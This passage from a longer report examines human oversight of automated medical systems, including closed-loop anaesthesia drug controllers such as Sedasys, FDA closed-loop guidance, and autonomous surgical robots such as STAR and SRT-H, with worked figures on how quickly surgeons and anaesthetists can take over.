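| The target stays still or the machine tracks it | The team holds the bone still, and a tracker follows the eye | Less certain, since changing tissue is a main reason to revise a plan |
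| The surgeon can inspect the plan without haste | The surgeon approves it before cutting starts | Lost, unless the machine waits for approval |
| Physical or programmed limits contain mistakes | Lockouts and cutting boundaries | Kept only if the model cannot change them |
| A pause does little harm | The machine can resume, or the surgeon can finish by hand | Depends on the tissue, and the surgeon may have to review a new plan before resuming |

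Some adjustment during the operation is acceptable. An eye tracker changes the laser's aim hundreds of times a second, and nobody expects the surgeon to approve each change. These changes only move the approved pattern along with the eye, so the cornea should still end up with the intended shape. But if a model increased the amount of tissue to be removed halfway through, it would change the result that the surgeon had approved.

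Asking the surgeon to approve every revision would quickly become impractical. If a model proposed one every ten seconds during a 40-minute cut, and the surgeon needed five seconds to judge each, the surgeon would have to make 240 decisions. The operation would take 20 minutes longer if the robot waited for them. The surgeon would probably start approving many of the revisions out of habit. Cho and colleagues suggest letting surgeons preview the robot's movements in a simulation, which would help them understand a revision but also take time.

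According to Cho and colleagues, surgeons usually still have to turn an AI system's suggestions into robot commands themselves, which leaves a moment for approval. Robots that remove bone from the spine autonomously are still being tested on cadavers, according to *Robot-assisted spinal surgery* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026).

Having the surgeon approve a range of plans in advance might be more workable. For example, an eye surgeon could let a model vary the treatment depth by up to 10 microns, while a separate fixed program prevented it from leaving less than 250 microns of tissue. The surgeon could check both limits without rushing. But the fixed program would need its own measurement of the cornea's thickness. If it relied on the model's estimate, an error in that estimate could make the plan unsafe and also keep the program from catching it.

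## Automatic drug control during anaesthesia: supervising a continuous controller

An automatic drug controller changes the dose so often during an operation that the anaesthetist cannot approve each change. Instead, the anaesthetist sets a target, such as a mean arterial pressure of 70 mmHg, and the machine adjusts the drug within fixed limits. In trials, this closed-loop control has mostly kept patients closer to the target than dosing by hand. But the better it works, the less the anaesthetist has to do, which may make taking over harder when the controller fails.

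### One cycle of the controller

Sriram, Abar and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic control of arterial blood pressure*, describe a controller that they tested in computer simulations and on two pigs. It repeats the same steps every five seconds:

1. It reads the blood pressure from a sensor connected to an artery.
2. It compares the reading with the target. The difference is the error, *e*.
3. It calculates a new infusion rate from the error.
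4. The pump runs at that rate for four seconds, then pauses for one second while the system takes the next reading.

The calculation adds three terms:

output = *K*p × *e* + *K*i × (error accumulated over time) + *K*d × (rate at which the error is changing)

The first term gives more drug the further the pressure is from the target. The second grows while the pressure stays off target, so a patient who responds weakly eventually gets a larger dose. The third reduces the dose when the pressure is approaching the target quickly, to avoid overshooting.

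In the example below, the constants (0.3, 0.014 and 0.01) come from the team's simulation and the pressures are invented. The drug raises blood pressure, the target is 70 mmHg, and the pressure has been at 62 mmHg for ten seconds.

| | First reading | Five seconds later |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure | 62 mmHg | 64 mmHg |
| Error | 8 | 6 |
| First term | 0.3 × 8 = 2.40 | 0.3 × 6 = 1.80 |
| Second term | 0.014 × 80 = 1.12 | 0.014 × 110 = 1.54 |
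| Third term | 0 | 0.01 × (−0.4) = −0.004 |
| Output | 3.52 | 3.34 |

The controller has cut the dose by about 5%, from 3.52 to 3.34. It would make 2,160 dosing decisions like this in a three-hour operation. An anaesthetist who spent two seconds approving each one would need 72 minutes in total, and could hardly judge in that time whether the new dose was better than the old one.

Controllers for anaesthetic depth work in a similar way but usually rely on the bispectral index, a number from 0 to 100 calculated from the brain's electrical activity. A lower number means deeper anaesthesia. The controller adjusts the dose of propofol, a drug that makes the patient unconscious, to keep the index near a target, commonly 50. *Robotic Anesthesia* explains that the CLADS controller allows for the time the monitor needs to average the brain signal and the time propofol needs to reach its peak effect.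 A controller that didn't account for these delays could keep adding propofol while earlier doses were still taking effect.

### What the trials found

*Closed-loop vasopressor systems for hemodynamic control in perioperative and critical care settings* pooled five randomised trials, with 176 patients in total, that compared automatic with manual control of drugs that raise blood pressure. Automatic control increased the share of time that blood pressure was within the target range by 34 percentage points (95% range 20 to 47) and reduced the share of time it was low by 18 points (8 to 29). It didn't significantly reduce time with high pressure. The size of the benefit varied considerably between trials.

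Individual studies show how closely a controller can manage blood pressure. *Closed-Loop Pharmacologic Control of Blood Pressure* describes a two-hour study by Rinehart and colleagues of 40 patients in intensive care after heart surgery. Patients had low blood pressure for 1.4% of the time with the controller and 12.5% without it. In *Systolic Arterial Pressure Control Using an Automated Closed-Loop System for Vasopressor Infusion*, 12 patients having abdominal surgery had blood pressure within 10% of the target for a median of 92.4% of the operation, though the study had no comparison group.

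The evidence on anaesthetic depth is similar. Liu, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Closed-Loop Control Better than Open-Loop Control of Profofol TCI Guided by BIS*, randomly assigned 180 surgical patients at three centres and found that the controller did better than manual adjustment. In *Clinical evaluation of bispectral index‐guided closed‐loop infusion of propofol for preschool children*, a trial of 120 children aged one to six, the controller kept the children at an adequate depth for more of the time than the anaesthetists did, and changed the propofol dose more often.

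These trials mainly measure how well a controller holds a measurement steady. As with the blood pressure warnings, better measurements don't necessarily mean fewer kidney injuries or deaths. The trials also don't show how well an anaesthetist copes when the controller fails.

The pigs were a harder test than the simulations. In the simulations, 95% of runs were within 5 mmHg of the target after about five minutes. In the first pig, the controller gave norepinephrine, which tightens the blood vessels, but the pressure never settled and was on target for only 57% of the time after first reaching it. In the second pig, which received a drug to lower its pressure, the pressure was on target for 94% of that time. The team adjusted the controller between runs and tested each drug in only one animal, so these results are weak evidence about which drug is easier to control.

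The first pig was also cold and bleeding because surgeons were removing its organs in a training exercise. Sriram and colleagues point out that the best treatment for this kind of shock is a blood transfusion, which a controller connected only to norepinephrine can't give. Someone has to recognise that the patient needs a different treatment, which is a larger task than checking that the machine is working.

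### Sedasys, a machine with strict limits

Sedasys, a machine made by Johnson & Johnson's Ethicon Endo-Surgery, gave propofol during colonoscopy and examinations of the gullet and stomach. It was used for adults without severe illness who needed light to moderate sedation, not general anaesthesia, so a doctor and nurse could run it without an anaesthetist in the room.

FDA's approval summary describes its built-in limits:

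| Situation | What the machine did |
|---|---|
| Clinician set the initial maintenance rate | Capped it at 75 micrograms per kilogram per minute |
| Clinician raised the rate | Blocked another increase for three minutes, and limited increases according to how the patient responded to a sound and a vibrating handset |
| Clinician gave an extra dose | Blocked another for 90 seconds |
| Oxygen was unavailable | Did not deliver propofol |
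| Blood oxygen fell to the yellow alarm level of 92% | Suspended the infusion, then resumed at a lower rate when the alarm cleared |
| A red alarm sounded for very low oxygen or stopped breathing | Stopped the infusion until a clinician restarted it |
| A red alarm sounded for blood pressure or heart rate | Left the infusion running for the clinician to assess |

According to *Case study*, published by the US National Science Foundation's statistics centre (NCSES), the sedation machine could lower the dose by itself but needed a clinician's approval to raise it. Requiring approval only for increases was practical because the machine could still act at once when a patient stopped breathing, and clinicians had time to consider deepening the sedation.

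The limits did not stop clinicians from giving an extra dose when the patient had low oxygen or had stopped breathing, although the machine warned them. This let clinicians override the machine, but also let them make a dangerous situation worse.

The main trial randomly assigned 1,000 patients at eight centres to propofol given by Sedasys or to the usual sedation with other drugs. During colonoscopy, blood oxygen fell below 90% for more than 15 seconds in 5% of Sedasys patients and 15% of the others. Sedasys patients also recovered faster. But 12 of 496 (2.4%) became more deeply sedated than intended, compared with 5 of 504 (1.0%). With only 17 cases, that difference could be due to chance. Because the two groups received different drugs, the effect of the machine also can't be separated from that of propofol.

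An advisory panel backed approval by eight votes to two in 2009, but FDA rejected the machine the following year, as AORN's *FDA Rejects Sedasys Computer-Assisted Propofol Sedation System* reports. FDA approved it in May 2013 on several conditions. The person managing sedation needed special training and could not take part in the procedure. An anaesthesia professional also had to be available on site, though FDA set no maximum response time.

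FDA also required Ethicon to study how users responded to alarms during procedures on 866 patients. Users had to assess the patient after every yellow alarm and give appropriate treatment after every red one. A single confirmed failure to respond could keep the on-site requirement in place. The study is an unusually direct test of human oversight because it measures what staff do during real procedures.

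Sedasys went on sale in October 2014, and Johnson & Johnson withdrew it in March 2016. The company denied that safety was the reason. AORN's *The Sinking of Sedasys* cites weak sales, restrictions on which patients could have it, and payment rules that often prevented clinics from keeping the savings. NCSES also cites opposition from anaesthetists and the machine's inability to raise the dose by itself. The safeguards probably made it less attractive to buy, because a clinic that wanted to save the cost of an anaesthetist still had to keep one nearby.

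### What regulators ask for

FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) covers closed-loop medical devices. The guidance isn't binding, but it asks makers for evidence that an assessor can check:

- If the device switches to a fallback mode that depends on the user, the maker should consider how long the user needs to respond, and verify that users can do what the mode requires. The mode should not get in the way of a takeover.
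- The display should show the current mode, past modes and how much drug the patient has received. It should also show when the device is nearing its limits, for example when it has given the maximum dose for longer than expected without reaching the target.
- Makers who include alarms for hazards should evaluate them under the international alarm standard or an equivalent method.
- If the instructions rely on a person to recognise danger and step in, tests with users should show that "reliance on user intervention constitutes an adequate risk control measure".

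Under the last recommendation, a maker that says an anaesthetist must watch the controller should also show that anaesthetists can do so well enough to prevent harm. Article 14 of the AI Act does not require this. The FDA adds that simulations may not reveal every mistake people make with automation, so some tests may need to take place during real use.

The matching international standard is IEC 60601-1-10, whose first edition warned that ordinary software testing may not be enough to keep risks acceptable in every patient and clinical situation (IEC, 2007). The final draft of an amendment (IEC, 2020) requires equipment to be able to log the target, the controller's output, the measured value and any other patient data the controller uses. An investigator could use this log to work out whether a harmful dose came from a bad reading, a bad calculation or a badly chosen target. The usability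 clause covers the current values of the same items.

These documents can be more concrete than Article 14, whose drafters had no common design to work from. The machines they cover all have a sensor, an algorithm and a pump or similar device, so regulators can list how each part might fail and ask how the machine and the user will respond. Still, FDA sets no maximum response time, and a manufacturer may propose a different approach.

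The standard and FDA's guidance suit learned controllers less well. The standard has included neural networks in its scope since 2007, but the guidance isn't intended to give specific recommendations on machine learning. FDA asks makers to describe the model, its training and how well the data represent the intended patients, and encourages them to discuss their test plans with it. An anaesthetist can roughly predict what the three-term formula will do when pressure falls. If a learned controller made an unexpected change, the anaesthetist would find it harder to tell a fault from a sensible response to something they had missed.

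Several controllers working at once would also be harder to follow. *Anesthesia Management via an Automated Control System for Propofol, Remifentanil, and Rocuronium* (Nagata, Matsuki and colleagues, 2023) compared anaesthetists with a system that controls three drugs. The FDA wants manufacturers to examine how such controllers affect each other. For example, propofol can lower blood pressure, so when one controller changes the propofol dose, another that manages blood pressure may respond.

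### Losing track of the patient

FDA's guidance lists loss of situational awareness as a hazard, meaning that users know less about the patient or the machine because the machine makes and carries out the decisions. Even a controller that works well can cause this. The guidance also lists complacency and loss of skill as hazards.

Suppose a patient is slowly losing blood and needs more and more norepinephrine to keep blood pressure at 70 mmHg. An anaesthetist working by hand might raise the dose from 4 to 12 micrograms a minute in four steps, and would probably start looking for bleeding after the second. A controller could make the same increase through 240 small changes over 20 minutes while the pressure stayed close to 70. If 12 micrograms a minute is the maximum dose, the pressure would start to fall only after the controller reached it, so the first blood pressure alarm would sound after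 more than 20 minutes of bleeding.

The FDA describes this hazard, in which automatic treatment keeps a measurement stable and so prevents the alarm that would reveal the patient's decline. Showing the dose helps only if someone looks at it. A warning that sounds when the dose has doubled would be more useful in this example, because it would come after about ten minutes if the dose rose steadily.

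The experiments described earlier give some indirect support for the concern. Most of the surgeons in the video study by Ryu and colleagues missed ureter injuries as they happened, so assigning someone to watch does not ensure they will notice a problem. But the study didn't compare watching with operating, so it can't show that passivity caused the failures. In the robot experiment, supervisors gave a familiar robot more time, so an anaesthetist who had seen a controller recover from many brief dips might wait too long.

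A separate problem is loss of skill, the concern in the Polish colonoscopy study. Anaesthetists who rarely adjust these drugs by hand could become slower at finding the right dose.

A more direct experiment would have anaesthetists manage a simulated patient, some by hand and some with a controller. The researchers could then stop the controller without warning, ask what dose the patient had been receiving and whether it was rising, and measure how long each group took to stabilise the patient. The FDA recommends similar training, in which users experience automation failures and their own complacency.

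Automation could also improve awareness, because an anaesthetist who doesn't have to keep adjusting a pump has more time to watch the operation and look for bleeding. Whether that outweighs following the dose less closely probably depends on how the anaesthetist uses the time.

### When a sensor fails

A disconnected pressure sensor is dangerous if the controller treats the missing signal as a pressure of zero. In the worked example, the error would jump from 6 to 70 and the output from 3.34 to about 27.6, increasing the dose more than eightfold after a single reading. The controller has to detect impossible readings, and a separate limit should cap the dose if it fails to.

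In the FDA's example of a better response, the device alerts the user and continues the drug at a predetermined, fixed rate. The screen shows the reason for the change, the amount of drug already delivered, the history of vital signs and a way to fix the problem. Before automatic control resumes, the device prompts the user to enter any treatment they gave in the meantime.

The recovery might go as follows with norepinephrine:

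| Time after disconnection | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 to 5 seconds | The controller detects the fault, sounds an alarm and switches to the fixed rate |
| 5 to 35 seconds | The anaesthetist reads the alarm and checks the recent doses and pressures |
| 35 to 80 seconds | The anaesthetist measures the pressure with an arm cuff and corrects the dose |
| 80 to 215 seconds | The pressure returns towards the target |

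The anaesthetist's times are assumptions. The time for the last stage is the 2.25 minutes that the controller took, on average, to bring the first pig's pressure close to the target. Manual recovery could take much longer. In a study cited by Sriram and colleagues, intensive care nurses following detailed instructions for norepinephrine needed a median of 32 minutes to reach their goals, though their patients may have started further from the target.

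Stopping the pump would be worse in this case. Norepinephrine has a half-life of about 2.4 minutes, so roughly a third would be gone by the time the anaesthetist corrected the dose at 80 seconds. The right fallback depends on the operation as well as the drug. With Sedasys, stopping the drug was usually safer, because a lightly sedated patient would wake up and breathe more easily. During major surgery, stopping the same drug could let the patient wake with an open wound.

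A sensor that gives a plausible but wrong reading is harder to deal with because no alarm sounds. Suppose someone raises the operating table 20 cm but leaves the pressure sensor on its stand. The sensor is now too low relative to the heart and reads about 15 mmHg too high. The screen shows 85 instead of 70, so the controller reduces norepinephrine until the screen shows 70 again. The true pressure is then 55.

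The anaesthetist sees a pressure exactly on target and a falling dose, which suggest that the patient is improving. The same error could fool someone dosing by hand, but that person would have to decide to reduce the drug just after the table moved, and might link the change in the reading to the move. The controller reduces the dose automatically, so the anaesthetist has no such decision to make. An arm cuff would reveal the low pressure, but only if someone took a reading and compared it with the main display.

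## Robots that operate on soft tissue: taking over from a moving machine

An automatic drug controller that loses its sensor can keep giving a fixed dose while the anaesthetist looks for the fault. A robot sewing bowel may have no equally safe default, because a needle halfway through the tissue can do damage whether it moves on, stays put or comes out. Soft tissue shifts and changes shape, so a plan the surgeon approved five minutes ago may no longer fit. Research robots deal with this by replanning during the operation or by choosing each movement from the camera image. In both cases a person may have to take over partway through a movement.

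### STAR: approving a plan for the stitches

The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) sews two ends of intestine together. *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis* (Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues, 2022) reports tests of it on artificial bowel and four live pigs. One arm holds a motorised suturing tool, and another holds a camera that tracks fluorescent markers on the tissue.

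1. During a pause in the animal's breathing, the software draws up two plans, one with evenly spaced stitches and one with extra stitches at the corners.
2. The operator selects and approves a plan.
3. The robot places a stitch, waits for an assistant to clear the loose thread, and pulls the stitch tight.
4. The camera measures the tissue again. If it has moved more than 3 mm, the robot asks the operator to start a new plan. Otherwise it suggests keeping the old one.
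5. If the stitch missed, the operator shifts the tool slightly and repeats it.

This is roughly Level 3 on the scale of autonomy, since the operator selects from what the robot proposes. For the live pigs, the team also had the operator fine-tune the robot's starting position and approve the firing of the needle, and set stricter limits on the robot's speed.

| | STAR, artificial bowel | STAR, four live pigs | Surgeon by hand, one live pig |
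|---|---|---|---|
| Stitches | 118 | 86 | 21 |
| Stitches needing adjustment | 20 (17%) | 29 (34%) | 9 (43%) |
| Average adjustment | 3.1 mm | 3.9 mm | Not measured |
| Largest adjustment | 6.0 mm | 8.2 mm | Not measured |
| Average duration | 55 minutes | 62 minutes | 26 minutes |

A person corrected one in three of STAR's stitches in live animals, twice as often as on the bench. Saeidi and colleagues attribute this to swelling, leaking gas, tools that bent and differences in the animals' size, among other things. The surgeon had to reposition the needle even more often, but operated on only one pig, which makes the comparison weak. A week later, two of STAR's four joins gave way at low pressure (0.12 and 0.23 psi), while the other two and the surgeon's held up to the test's limit of 1.2 psi.

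The robot waits between stitches, which helps with oversight. The operator can look at a finished stitch, decide that it missed and repeat it, though this usually leaves an extra needle hole.

### SRT-H: one model instructs, another moves

The Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer (SRT-H), developed at Johns Hopkins University and elsewhere, controls da Vinci robotic arms without giving the surgeon a plan to approve. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) used imitation learning to train it to clip and cut the gallbladder's duct and artery. In imitation learning, a model learns to reproduce what people did when they saw similar images.

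According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary of the research, the high-level model processes the five latest endoscope frames every three seconds and outputs the next step in words, such as "grab gallbladder". It also outputs a flag for whether the robot needs to recover from a mistake, and a correction, such as moving the left gripper closer. The low-level model receives the correction if the flag indicates a mistake and the next step otherwise, and turns that instruction into about two seconds of arm movement.

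To teach the robot to recover from errors, the team put it in bad positions, such as beside a tube it should have been gripping, and recorded how a person corrected them. *ImitateCholec*, a public dataset for the same task, contains more than 18,000 demonstrations of normal and recovery movements from 34 pig gallbladders.

The researchers then ran SRT-H on eight gallbladders it had not seen, all outside the body. It completed the 17 steps on each without human intervention, apart from routine help with loading clips and changing tools. ZME Science reports an average of six self-corrections per procedure. In one video on the *SRT-H* (2025) project page, the clip applier moves toward both tubes at once until the high-level model redirects it to one.

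Eight successes out of eight are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 37% (95% confidence interval). The organs did not bleed or move with breathing. The robot only clipped and cut, so it did not have to dissect its way to the ducts, which is when surgeons tend to confuse them.

The self-corrections are probably the most important part of the result. If each of 17 steps worked 99% of the time and the robot could not recover from errors, it would finish only 84% of operations. The high-level model correctly flagged whether a correction was needed 95% of the time, but it picked the right correction, out of 18 types, only 70% of the time. With a decision every three seconds, 95% accuracy would mean about one wrong flag a minute, though many of these would do no harm because the next decision follows so soon.

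The instructions are in ordinary language, so a surgeon can in principle replace one by speaking. According to the project page, autonomous systems should be easy to guide in this way, and spoken corrections could also help the robot improve. But nobody needed to correct the robot in the eight final tests, so those tests don't show whether speech works when the robot is about to injure someone.

### From organs to live animals

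In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) attached sensors to a surgeon's ordinary instruments and recorded 849 attempts at removing the appendix in four live rabbits. They trained a model on these recordings and ran it on four other live rabbits, using an instrument that cuts with electric current.

The surgeon placed the instruments, handed over control, and pressed a key to indicate the phase of the operation. The surgeon could take back control at any moment. The robot completed three of the four operations, with 34, 17 and 15 seconds of autonomous control. In the fourth, the surgeon handed over the left arm in an awkward position. Software that enforces the joint limits stopped the robot before it touched any tissue, and the team finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the week of observation.

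A robot can also assist a surgeon. *Supervised Mixture-of-Experts for Surgical Grasping and Retraction* (Mazza, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes one trained to grasp the piece of bowel the surgeon points to, pull it straight and keep it under tension while the surgeon operates. It succeeded in 17 of 20 trials on artificial bowel and 12 of 15 on pig bowel outside the body. The team has also run it in live pigs, but calls those results preliminary and gives no success rate.

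*Johns Hopkins tests surgical robots in simulated operating rooms* (Health Data Management, November 2026) reported that the computer scientist Mathias Unberath had shown a robot performing part of a gallbladder operation on a live pig. Axel Krieger, who worked on both STAR and SRT-H, had announced this as the next step a year earlier. By contrast, surgeons operated the humanoid robots that removed pigs' gallbladders in July 2026, as Cockerill (2026) reports in *World First*.

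All of this remains experimental. Krieger said in Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025) that the FDA had recently approved a camera system that follows the operation by itself, and that he expected automatic suction and tissue holding within a few years. He thought automating whole procedures, such as gallbladder removal, would take considerably longer.

### Five ways to intervene

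The surgeon in these experiments can "take over" in several ways. Any of them can be the right choice, but can injure the patient if done at the wrong moment.

| Action | When it helps | When it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the motors and lock the brakes | A free instrument is heading for the wrong tissue | The instrument grips tissue that keeps moving, or its jaws need power to stay shut |
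| Hold still, keeping grip and tension | The surgeon needs time to think | The grip is itself the mistake, such as jaws crushing a duct |
| Withdraw the instrument | A free instrument is too close to a vessel | A needle is in the tissue, or a clamp is holding a vessel |
| Correct by speech | The error is small and nothing is at immediate risk | Harm is a second or two away, or the robot could misunderstand |
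| Assume manual control | The robot cannot finish the task | The surgeon does not know what each instrument is holding |

Suppose a robot's left arm is clamping a bleeding artery when its right arm starts to drift towards the bile duct. Withdrawing both arms would protect the duct but reopen the artery. Stopping both would work only if the clamp stays shut without power. The surgeon needs a separate stop control for each arm, so they can stop the right one while the left keeps the artery clamped.

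Stopping a robot affects tissue differently from having it hold still, though the two look the same on a screen. For the bench tests of STAR, Saeidi and colleagues moved the artificial bowel by 3 mm, 14 times a minute, to imitate breathing. If a gripper holding that bowel had its brakes locked, it would tug on the tissue every 4.3 seconds. A robot that holds actively could follow the movement and keep the tension steady, but it would have to keep running and could therefore keep making mistakes.

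Speech is a slow way to correct a moving robot. At an ordinary speaking rate of 150 words a minute, a seven-word correction takes 2.8 seconds, and an instrument moving at 10 mm per second travels 28 mm in that time. "Left" could also mean the surgeon's left, the patient's left or the left of the picture. Speech is better suited to a robot that is waiting or moving slowly, for example when it has gripped the gallbladder a little too low.

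Manual control has its own risks. The surgeon's hands and the instruments start in different positions, so the software has to match them, including how tightly each jaw is closed, before it lets the surgeon move anything. Otherwise the surgeon could open a clamp by picking up the handle. Manual control is also not always safer. Yee and colleagues monitored how far each instrument strained against its entry point in the rabbit's abdomen, with a limit of 5 mm. The robot never exceeded 0.84 mm under its own control, and every breach of the limit that day occurred while a person was steering it.

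Handing over a camera is much easier. *Autonomous Laparoscope Control through Unified Mechanics-Based Representation of Multimodal Intraoperative Information* (2026) describes a robot that, in a live pig, alternated between following the instruments and letting the surgeon move the camera by a handle. Since the camera holds no tissue, the surgeon can switch without first working out what might tear or bleed.

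If the surgeon has to abandon the robot, the equipment may be in the way. *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* (Kuzmych, Lococo and colleagues, 2026) states that in chest surgery, removing a robot with several entry points in an emergency means taking out multiple trocars (the tubes that the instruments pass through) and repositioning the patient. Surgeons who put all the instruments through one incision report that they can switch to another technique faster.

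The team also needs to know who may intervene. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026) warns that decisions by an AI model could cause confusion about who is in charge. An assistant who sees a clamp slipping should know whether the surgeon or the software is already dealing with it.

### How long a takeover takes

A surgeon taking over from a robot has two response times, one for stopping the wrong movement and another for regaining useful control. Stopping quickly can keep an instrument from injuring an artery, but if the artery is already bleeding, it will keep bleeding until the surgeon has enough control to treat it.

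In their rabbit experiment, Yee and colleagues made a rare measurement of how quickly robot arms respond to commands. They found a delay of 85 milliseconds, followed by a gradual response with a time constant of 205 milliseconds. If the commanded position stops advancing, an arm that had been moving steadily will therefore travel a further distance equal to its speed multiplied by 0.29 seconds, the sum of the two. A separate emergency brake would probably stop it sooner.

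The table adds this to the average of 0.55 seconds that volunteers needed to tell one letter from another and press a button.

| Speed of the instrument | Travel while the person reacts | Travel while the arm catches up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 mm per second, the rabbit robot's limit | 27.5 mm | 14.5 mm | 42 mm |
| 10 mm per second | 5.5 mm | 2.9 mm | 8.4 mm |
| 2 mm per second | 1.1 mm | 0.6 mm | 1.7 mm |

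For an instrument 3 mm from an artery, the highest safe speed would be 3.6 mm per second, assuming the person overseeing it has nothing else to do. At its top speed, the rabbit robot would move far too fast for a person to correct, so the surgeon's freedom to take back control "at any moment" could have prevented a slow wrong movement but not a sudden one.

Regaining control can involve working out what a robot has done and correcting it, which can take much longer than pressing a button. In the live pigs, people spent an average of 10.2 minutes per operation supervising STAR, or about 28 seconds per stitch. The rabbit robot finished two of its operations in less than 10.2 minutes. The STAR figure covers corrections and other supervision without an emergency, so it doesn't show how fast a surgeon could take control of a moving robot.

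A simulator test of takeover would need to record how soon the surgeon stops the robot and how soon the surgeon makes the first correct movement by hand. Researchers could make the robot err without warning, then measure both times. They should also count the mistakes made in between, such as releasing the wrong clamp, because taking over quickly but dropping a vessel is worse than taking over slowly.

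### Making more time

The simplest remedy is to slow the robot down. Krieger said his team ran SRT-H "quite slow" so that people could intervene, and it took about 41% longer than an expert surgeon in a small comparison. In live pigs, extra speed limits on STAR contributed to operations that took more than twice as long as the surgeon's. More time under anaesthetic is a real drawback, and watching a slow robot for an hour may be harder than watching a fast one for 20 minutes, because supervisors easily lose track. A robot could save some of this time by slowing down only near vessels and ducts, if it can locate them.

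Pausing only before irreversible steps adds much less time, because an operation contains few of them. SRT-H makes only two cuts when it clips and cuts the two tubes. The scoring rules in *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), which describes a simulator for testing such robots, require the scissors to go between the second and third clips, pull the duct a few millimetres away and then close. A robot could wait before closing the scissors, with the blades around the duct, while the surgeon counts the clips and confirms that this is the right tube. Ten seconds for each check would add 20 seconds to the operation. Approving every needle, as STAR's operator did, means about 21 approvals per operation, enough for some of them to become habit.

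The rabbit robot replaced most of this pause with automatic checks. Current could flow only if the model's signal passed a threshold, the model output two requests for current in a row, the jaw was closed, the system was armed, and an operator's safety switch allowed it. These checks work faster than a person, and the jaw was closed whenever the robot applied current. But none of them tests whether the jaw has closed on the right tissue, which is what a surgeon would want to know.

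Requests for help give the surgeon time by starting the takeover earlier. STAR requests help when the tissue has moved more than 3 mm. This trigger is simple and fairly trustworthy because it depends on a measurement rather than the robot's assessment of its own performance. But the planned stitches were also 3 mm apart, so the tissue could shift by nearly that distance without triggering a request. The robot also did not detect missed stitches, so a person had to spot the 29 that needed adjusting in live pigs. Saeidi and colleagues leave automatic detection to future work.

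SRT-H's correction flag is close to a request for help, but the robot uses it to correct itself. The robot could also alert the surgeon, for example after two failed corrections in a row. An alert at every flag would interrupt the surgeon about six times per operation, mostly for problems the robot could solve.

The timing of a request to take over matters as much as whether it comes. In the operation on the fourth rabbit, the software stopped the robot before it had touched anything, so the team could carry on by hand. If it had stopped the robot ten seconds later, a surgeon could have been left with the appendix half cut.

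### When the robot is wrong and does not ask

A robot may make a mistake that its own checks don't catch. Yee and colleagues built a model that recognised the phase of the operation from video to determine whether the robot should grasp, lift or cut. In live rabbits, the model's output matched the surgeon's judgement on only 24.6% of the robot's steps. In earlier tests on rabbit cadavers, it had typically jumped to the final phase, cutting, within 11 seconds. It was designed never to return to an earlier phase, so it could not correct the error.

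The surgeon supplied the phase by hand instead, so a person decided when to cut and the robot handled the movements. This oversight didn't depend on the surgeon's reflexes. If the robot had relied on its own estimate, the surgeon would have had to notice a wrong phase from the instruments' behaviour. A confidence threshold might not have helped, because models can give wrong answers with high confidence when images differ from their training data, as the team says the cadaver images did.

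Mazza and colleagues saw a similar failure in a general-purpose robot model that they tested for comparison. It failed all 20 attempts at the task, and often began to pull before it had secured the bowel or acted before the surgeon was ready. A robot can start the wrong movement smoothly, without the hesitation that a human assistant would probably show before pulling too early.

In SRT-H, the high-level model can correct an arm that misses its target, but if it names the wrong target, the low-level model will accurately carry out the wrong instruction. People labelled steps in the training data by position, for example "place second clip on left tube". If a patient's anatomy put the common bile duct on the left, the robot could clip it without raising a correction flag or making any unusual movement that the surgeon might notice. The best defence is for the surgeon to identify the duct independently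 during the pause before the cut.

The recovery training also covers only mistakes that somebody anticipated. Krieger described becoming "a bit of a robot whisperer", predicting how the robot might fail and adding those failures to the data. The mistakes left for the surgeon to handle are therefore likely to be ones that nobody predicted.

### Testing in simulated operating rooms

Simulation can reveal such mistakes before a robot is used on a patient. Unberath's group at Johns Hopkins records a real operating room, builds a three-dimensional digital copy and runs the robot's software in it many times, varying the lighting, the viewpoint and the position of objects. The researchers then try a selected version on a physical robot in a mock operating room. In the demonstration that Health Data Management describes, a humanoid robot cleared away bottles after a procedure, which is much easier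 and far less dangerous than surgery.

Unberath's argument still applies to surgery. A machine that follows a fixed plan, such as a bone-milling robot, needs testing for accuracy and repeatability. A machine that chooses its next movement also needs testing across the range of anatomy, operating rooms and events it will face, because one successful operation shows only that success is possible.

Yee and colleagues tested 31 designs and show why it helps to let the robot act in a simulator instead of just comparing its predictions with a surgeon's recorded movements. As they let more of the vision model adapt during training, its average prediction error fell from 0.152 to 0.142. But the share of simulated operations in which an instrument strained dangerously against its entry point rose from 6% to 69%, so choosing among these versions by prediction error alone would have meant choosing the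 most dangerous one.

Simulations are sometimes wrong too. The team's chosen design had dangerous strain in 19% of simulated operations but none on the physical robot, and a simulation could equally understate the danger. Under the rules in *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK*, reviewers count a run as a failure if impossible physics affected its outcome. This is a cautious way to measure success, but such a run is weak evidence of what the robot would do in a patient.

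These tests mostly evaluate the robot alone. To learn whether a surgeon could rescue the patient, researchers would have to put a surgeon in the simulation, with the actual pedals and displays, and reproduce the failures they had found. Simulation is well suited to this because it would be unethical to make a robot injure a patient's artery just to measure how quickly the surgeon reacts.

### What patients expect from the supervising surgeon

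All the patients interviewed for *Patients' perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery* expected a surgeon in the room. One was concerned about response time, fearing a glitch that would make it "too late for the surgeon to correct".

Of the 50 patients, all from one American medical centre, 56% were quite or extremely willing to have such an operation. Fewer than half were that willing if the robot controlled the instruments, and only 14% if it made decisions that could cause a disability. Some were more comfortable with simpler operations, such as removing an appendix, than with brain surgery. Only about one in ten of the people approached took part, so the percentages may not represent patients in general.

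Nearly all the patients wanted the surgeon to have a high level of control over every part of the operation, including the instruments, but 38% also wanted the robot to have a high level of control over the instruments. The surgeon and the robot can both have this control if the robot pauses before each cut or moves slowly enough for the surgeon to stop it. But when the robot moves at 50 mm per second near an artery, the surgeon can do little more than watch. The patients also wanted to know what the robot would do before they agreed to surgery. A consent form that promises supervision by a surgeon should therefore list which of the robot's movements the surgeon could stop in time.

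## Proposals for an oversight rule that can be tested

A consent form cannot list the movements a surgeon could stop in time unless someone has measured which ones those are, and Article 14 of the AI Act does not clearly require that measurement. Researchers, surgeons and a British commission have proposed more specific duties, most of which an assessor could check.

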